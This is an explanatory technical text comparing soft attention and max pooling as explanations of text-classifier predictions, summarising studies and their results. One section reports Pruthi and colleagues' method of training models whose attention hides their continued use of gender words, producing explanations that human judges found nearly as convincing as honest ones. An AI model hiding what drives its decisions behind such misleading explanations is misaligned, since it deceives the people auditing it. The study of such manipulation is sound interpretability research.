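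Splitting the 0.99 between the two words requires another rule, as do the activation functions inside a Transformer. The sum would also fail to hold if the same layer followed max pooling. The linear layer makes the decomposition exact, and the hard choice only determines how many tokens share the credit.

### Can different weights give the same prediction?

Researchers began arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the argument concerned simple LSTM classifiers that, unlike Transformers, have a single attention mechanism.

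In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether very different weights lead to a different prediction. Both should be true if the weights explain the prediction.

In the first test, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On seven text-classification datasets, the average τ for LSTMs was between 0.08 and 0.47. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, since each of its vectors can reflect the whole text. If so, the result is more about how the encoder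 mixes information across words than about soft pooling, and it applies equally to max pooling over a Transformer.

For the second test, they kept the vectors fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. The exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes, where changing the weights changed the predictions considerably, probably because a few words determine the label.

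Such alternative weights are easy to find because the soft-pooling score is a weighted average, and many sets of weights give the same average. If three tokens have values of 3, 2 and 1, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a score of 2, but the contributions are 1.5, 0 and 0.5 in the first case and 0, 2 and 0 in the second. If an encoder has copied the same evidence to every position, the values are nearly equal, and almost any weights give nearly the same score.

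Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. The network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one number constant.

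They therefore trained complete models to match the original's predictions while using attention as different from the original's as possible. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69. On film reviews, they reached an average divergence of 0.405 with an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. So alternative weights exist in real models, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

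Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the weights would help a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows that network's F1 with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
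| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The alternative weights were much less useful, except on anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. This is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to find informative words, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a word can be informative to a second network without having much effect on the first network's decision.

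They also found that attention sometimes hardly matters. On news articles, an LSTM with equal attention weights had an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned ones. They argue that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions when the task doesn't require it.

### Weights compared with contributions

The classifiers in these experiments had a linear layer after the pooling, so exact contributions could have been computed. Serrano and Smith came closest to testing these contributions. Besides removing the single vector with the highest weight, they removed vectors one at a time until the decision changed. They compared several orders of removal, including by attention weight, by the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of the slope and the weight.

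With a linear final layer, the slope for a token is its value multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token, so the third order ranks tokens by their contributions. (With more than two classes, the value has to compare the predicted class's score with an average of all the classes' scores, weighted by their probabilities.)

In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the slope order needed fewer removals than the weight order to change the decision in more than half of the documents. The product order often did slightly better than the slope order. These results favour contributions over weights, although Serrano and Smith presented the product only as an alternative ranking.

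Even the better orders often required removing a large share of the vectors. The share was highest with LSTM-like encoders, lower with filters over neighbouring words, and much lower with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention weights also did about as well as the slopes, or better. This again suggests that the encoder's mixing causes much of the trouble.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

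Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer could deliberately make attention misleading. They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − total attention on those words)

The penalty is close to zero when the words get almost no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 100%. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers had removed some of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender helped to predict the label. An LSTM gave gender words 50.3% of its attention and was 96.4% accurate. After training with the penalty, it gave them less than 0.01% and was 96.7% accurate. With those words anonymised, accuracy was 93.3%,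 so the model trained with the penalty was evidently still using gender.

Three graduate students then judged 50 highlighted biographies from each model. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the altered model's. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions. The original model scored 3.00 out of 4 and the altered model 2.67, so the false explanations looked nearly as convincing as the original ones.

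The models had two ways to keep using the words. A model without an encoder made their vectors longer. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 300 contributes 3.0, as much as a weight of 0.75 on a value of 4. Multiplying weight by value would reveal this. The LSTM instead moved the information to neighbouring positions. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on all the gender words to zero in a gender-identification task, the LSTM's accuracy stayed above 99%, while the accuracy of the model without an encoder fell to about 50%. Multiplying weight by value wouldn't reveal the LSTM's method, because the contributions would be assigned to the neighbouring positions.

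The manipulation did not always work. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a film review with an irrelevant sentence attached, moving attention off the review lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed at about 90%.

### Which criticisms apply to max pooling?

None of these four studies tested max pooling, so applying their findings to it takes some argument.

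Max pooling largely avoids the shuffling problem because it selects tokens by their filter values and has no separate weights that someone could change while leaving the vectors alone. In the earlier example, "dull" had the highest value for the first filter, 2.0, and contributed 3.0. If the filter took its value from "plot" instead, the contribution would fall to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and the document score would fall with it. Another token could replace the selected token without much effect only if their values were nearly equal.

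With hard attention, as with soft attention, a differently trained network can give the same predictions but different explanations. Someone could train a max-pooling classifier to match another's predictions while taking its maxima from different words, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with soft attention. Schmaltz's caveat about non-identifiable weights concerns the same problem.

Moving information between positions would also hide a word from the max-pool decomposition. In a Transformer, self-attention can carry the gender from "Ms." to "practices", where a filter can detect it, and the decomposition would then assign the contribution to "practices". Lengthening the vectors would not hide a word, since a contribution already includes the size of the filter value.

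Jain and Wallace mention hard attention as a promising alternative because the selected inputs are "by construction responsible for model output". This is true of select-then-predict models, which delete the unselected words before encoding, though the selected words may not show why the selector chose them. It isn't true of max pooling over a Transformer's output vectors, because each vector already mixes information from other words.

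### Attention values as word labels

Rei and Søgaard used attention to label words, which requires a cut-off as well as a ranking. A small network turns each token's vector into an unrestricted number e(n). The logistic function σ then gives a raw score between 0 and 1, and dividing by the total gives the weight:

r(n) = σ(e(n))

a(n) = r(n) / (r(1) + … + r(N))

The decision to mark a word is partly separate from how the network classifies the sentence. The method marks a word if its raw score r(n) is above 0.5, but the classifier pools with the normalised weights a(n), so the overall level of the raw scores doesn't affect the sentence's score. Raw scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and so do raw scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The prediction is identical, but the method marks two words in the first case and none in the second. Only the added penalties on the highest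 and lowest scores push the raw scores towards a level suited to labelling.

The cut-off matters a lot in practice. On the uncertainty data, Rei and Søgaard also scored words by gradients from the same network. The gradients ranked the words fairly well, with a mean average precision of 80.38 against 87.86 for attention. But they have no natural cut-off, and the one Rei and Søgaard devised gave an F1 of 16.18, compared with 73.26 for attention.

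Raw scores don't show whether a word counts for or against a label. Rei and Søgaard trained one model to detect favourable tweets and another to detect unfavourable ones, and both gave a high score to the word "disappointing". The word helps the first model rule out a favourable label, so marking it as favourable is wrong even if the model relied on it. A signed contribution could distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. The models' F1 for labelling individual words was 30.45 for favourable tweets and 19.23 for unfavourable ones, compared with 42.24 and 37.02 for models trained on word labels.

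### Sharpening the weights

When Bujel and colleagues attached this kind of attention to RoBERTa in 2021, it spread over whole sentences. They countered this by raising every raw score to a power β before dividing by the total:

a(n) = r(n)^β / (r(1)^β + … + r(N)^β)

| Raw score | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00002 |

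As β grows, the weights approach hard attention that selects one token for the whole document, rather than one for each filter. If two tokens tie, their weights stay equal however large β is.

Sharpening the attention scores only after training would be of little use. In the sentence about the Th17 cell, ordinary attention gave every token a score of 0.99, and equal scores stay equal when raised to any power. Training with β helps because it rewards the network for separating the scores. In the network trained with β = 2, "may" and "seems" still scored 0.99 and "not" scored 0.94, but no other token scored above 0.15.

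The table shows results on two collections of essays by English learners, FCE and the BEA 2019 shared task collection. MAP is mean average precision.

| Method | FCE, word F1 | FCE, MAP | BEA 2019, word F1 | BEA 2019, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 23.19 | 33.95 | 16.73 | 27.01 |
| LSTM with soft attention | 28.73 | 48.56 | 18.53 | 31.69 |
| LIME | 24.60 | 37.90 | 2.09 | 31.41 |
| Best single self-attention head | 24.34 | 48.04 | 19.69 | 40.55 |
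| RoBERTa with soft attention | 32.16 | 48.90 | 22.92 | 35.79 |
| RoBERTa with sharpened attention | 33.31 | 53.91 | 24.35 | 41.07 |

Sharpening improved the rankings by about five points on both collections, but F1 by only about one point. On the uncertainty data, where ordinary soft attention had almost failed, sharpening raised F1 by nearly 59 points.

On FCE, Schmaltz's max-pool model has a word F1 of 41.47, 8.2 points above sharpened attention. Pooling may account for only part of this gap. Schmaltz used the larger BERT with frozen weights, while Bujel and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa and trained with penalties on the highest and lowest scores. With a similar added loss, the max-pool model scored 38.0, which narrows the gap to 4.7 points.

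If anything, tuning favours soft attention, because Bujel and colleagues chose β from four values partly by looking at word labels in the development data, whereas Schmaltz chose his model without any word labels. Schmaltz also labels words by their contributions plus the bias, while Bujel and colleagues use raw attention scores, which leave out the value vectors. Some of the gap could come from this difference in scoring.

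### When the document is long

Sharpened attention works much worse on long documents. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) tested it on film reviews in which annotators had marked the evidence. They used Longformer, a Transformer that saves computation on long texts by restricting which positions attend to each other. Each table cell gives the results for detecting favourable reviews, then unfavourable ones.

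| Method | Review F1 | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 5.46 / 6.02 |
| Longformer, sharpened attention | 93.41 / 93.52 | 6.89 / 8.34 |
| Longformer, ranked attention | 92.63 / 93.92 | 14.13 / 19.62 |
| RoBERTa on each sentence, ranked attention | 91.85 / 90.82 | 25.46 / 27.27 |

With sharpened attention, Longformer classified the reviews well but located the evidence hardly better than chance. Most of its token scores were close to 1. The researchers suspect this is because the penalties act only on the highest and lowest score in each document. On average, only 5% of the tokens ever received a signal from these penalties during training.

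Their ranked version pushes the highest-scoring k% of tokens towards the document's label and all the others towards 0. The value of k can come from the share of words that annotators marked, so the method may still need some word-level information.

The largest improvement came from running RoBERTa on each sentence separately and applying attention only afterwards, across all the sentences. Each vector then contains information only from its own sentence, so evidence can't spread through the review. Review F1 was 1.6 points lower for favourable reviews and 2.7 points lower for unfavourable ones than with Longformer and sharpened attention. The same arrangement should help max pooling, since a winning position could then be credited only with evidence from its own sentence.

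The researchers also tested whole essays by learners, with the writer's proficiency as the label and the individual errors as the evidence. On FCE, sharpened attention had the highest word F1, 24.81, but only because it marked most of the words. Its F0.5, which penalises false alarms more heavily, was 17.64, compared with 23.40 for the ranked version.

### Sparse weights between soft and hard

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every token keeps some share in the pooled vector. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, can give a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every unrestricted score e(n) and cuts off negative results:

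a(n) = the larger of e(n) − τ and 0

The threshold is the number that makes the weights add up to one. Entmax is a family of functions that connects softmax with sparsemax through a setting α. For α above 1,

a(n) = (the larger of (α − 1)·e(n) − τ and 0)^(1/(α − 1))

Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 the weights approach those of softmax. The table shows the weights for three invented scores.

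| Score e(n) | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsemax gives the top-scoring token all the weight if its score leads the next by 1 or more. Otherwise, several tokens share the weight, and their shares change gradually as the scores change. If a linear layer follows, the contributions add up exactly, also change gradually, and are exactly zero for tokens that get no weight.

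Unlike max pooling, sparsemax still uses one set of weights for every feature in the pooled vector. A token whose score is well below the threshold also gets no training signal, since a small change to its vector has no effect on the output. The weights must add up to one whether a sentence contains several errors or none. Bujel and colleagues cite this kind of restriction as their reason for using the logistic function instead of softmax or sparsemax.

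### Training attention on human rationales

Recent work has also tried to make attention agree with human annotations by training on them. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) took the attention from the CLS token to the other tokens in one head of BERT's eighth layer. They added a loss on the squared difference between these weights and a mask with a 1 for every word that annotators had marked. The table compares this supervised attention with that of an ordinary BERT on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English social-media posts.

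| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Token F1 against annotators | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Hard-attention explanations agree with annotators much more than soft-attention explanations do, but the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. The words highlighted by hard attention support the prediction better on their own, but removing them lowers the model's confidence slightly less (the comprehensiveness test). Eilertsen and colleagues describe the hard-attention explanations as more faithful, which the comprehensiveness result doesn't support.

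They also report similar results whichever head they trained in layers 6 to 11. This makes the method robust, but it also suggests that training can make almost any head match the annotators' pattern without much effect on the predictions, so a match isn't good evidence that the head determined the label.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) leaves BERT's attention unchanged and trains a separate network, ExpNet, to interpret it. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one from CLS to the token and one from the token to CLS in each of the 12 heads. It uses a hidden layer of 16 units to turn these weights into the probability that people would mark the token. ExpNet has only 417 trainable parameters.

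Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. Its token F1 was 0.473 on hate speech, 0.468 on ungrammatical sentences and 0.398 on film-review sentences. The best of 13 existing methods scored 0.396, 0.356 and 0.350. However, the comparison favours ExpNet, because it could mark any number of tokens in each text, while the existing methods had to mark a fixed number.

The results show that attention patterns contain information about which words people consider important, and that some of this information carries over between tasks. The results don't measure faithfulness. Mihaila preferred agreement with people as the standard because removing words creates unnatural texts. But ExpNet receives nothing from the classifier's final layer. Reversing that layer's weights would flip every two-class prediction and change the sign of the contributions, but ExpNet would still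 highlight the same words.

### Weighing the two kinds of pooling

Soft and hard attention treat repeated words differently. Suppose "The plot was dull" contained a second "dull" with the same vector and attention score. Under softmax, each copy would contribute 0.5, and the total would rise from 0.65 to 1.04. Under max pooling, only one copy would contribute, and the total would stay the same. Soft attention shows that both words provide evidence, but its total also depends on how often the evidence appears.

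That dependence is useful when the label concerns the whole text. Suppose a filter gives every misspelling 2.0 and every other word zero. In a 20-word text, max pooling gives 2.0 whether there is one misspelling or ten, while an equally weighted average gives 0.1 for one and 1.0 for ten. Max pooling suits detecting whether a sentence contains an error, and the average suits judging the writer's proficiency. Learned attention can come close to either, because it can concentrate its weight on the misspellings or spread it across the text.

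Soft attention trains more tokens at once, though not equally. With softmax, the slope of the document score with respect to e(n) is a(n) · (v·t(n) − S). In the review, this is +0.47 for "dull" and −0.39 for "plot", so if the review is unfavourable, training shifts attention towards "dull". If "dull" had a weight of 0.001 and S stayed the same, the slope would be about 0.002. A token with a near-zero soft-attention weight is therefore trained almost as slowly as one that isn't the maximum for any filter under max pooling.

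The table compares hard and soft attention, each followed by a linear layer. "Proved" means the entry follows from the formulas, "measured" means it comes from an experiment, and "argued" means it is a reasonable inference that hasn't been tested directly.

| | Max pooling, filters of width 1 | Soft attention with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | Yes (proved) | Yes (proved) |
| Sparsity | Zero for every token that wins no filter (proved) | Every token keeps some weight (proved) |
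| Sign | Contributions can be negative (proved) | Contributions can be negative, weights can't (proved) |
| Small changes in the vectors | Credit can jump to another token (proved) | Credit changes gradually (proved) |
| Identical copies of a word | One copy gets the credit (proved) | Copies share it equally (proved) |
| Training signal | Reaches only the winners (proved) | Reaches every token, but weakly where the weight is low (proved) |
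| Sentence F1 on FCE, without a Transformer | 84.24, with filters of width 3 to 5 (measured) | 85.14, with an LSTM and a tanh layer (measured) |
| Word F1 on FCE, with a Transformer | 41.47 (measured) | 33.31, with sharpened weights and a tanh layer (measured) |
| Diffuse evidence | May miss how widespread it is (argued) | Can reflect its extent, but may dilute a single strong word (argued) |

The measured rows are the least certain part of this comparison, because the systems differ in much more than pooling. A better-controlled test would put both kinds of pooling on the same frozen encoder, follow each with a linear layer, train them with the same losses, and score both sets of word contributions against the annotators' marks.
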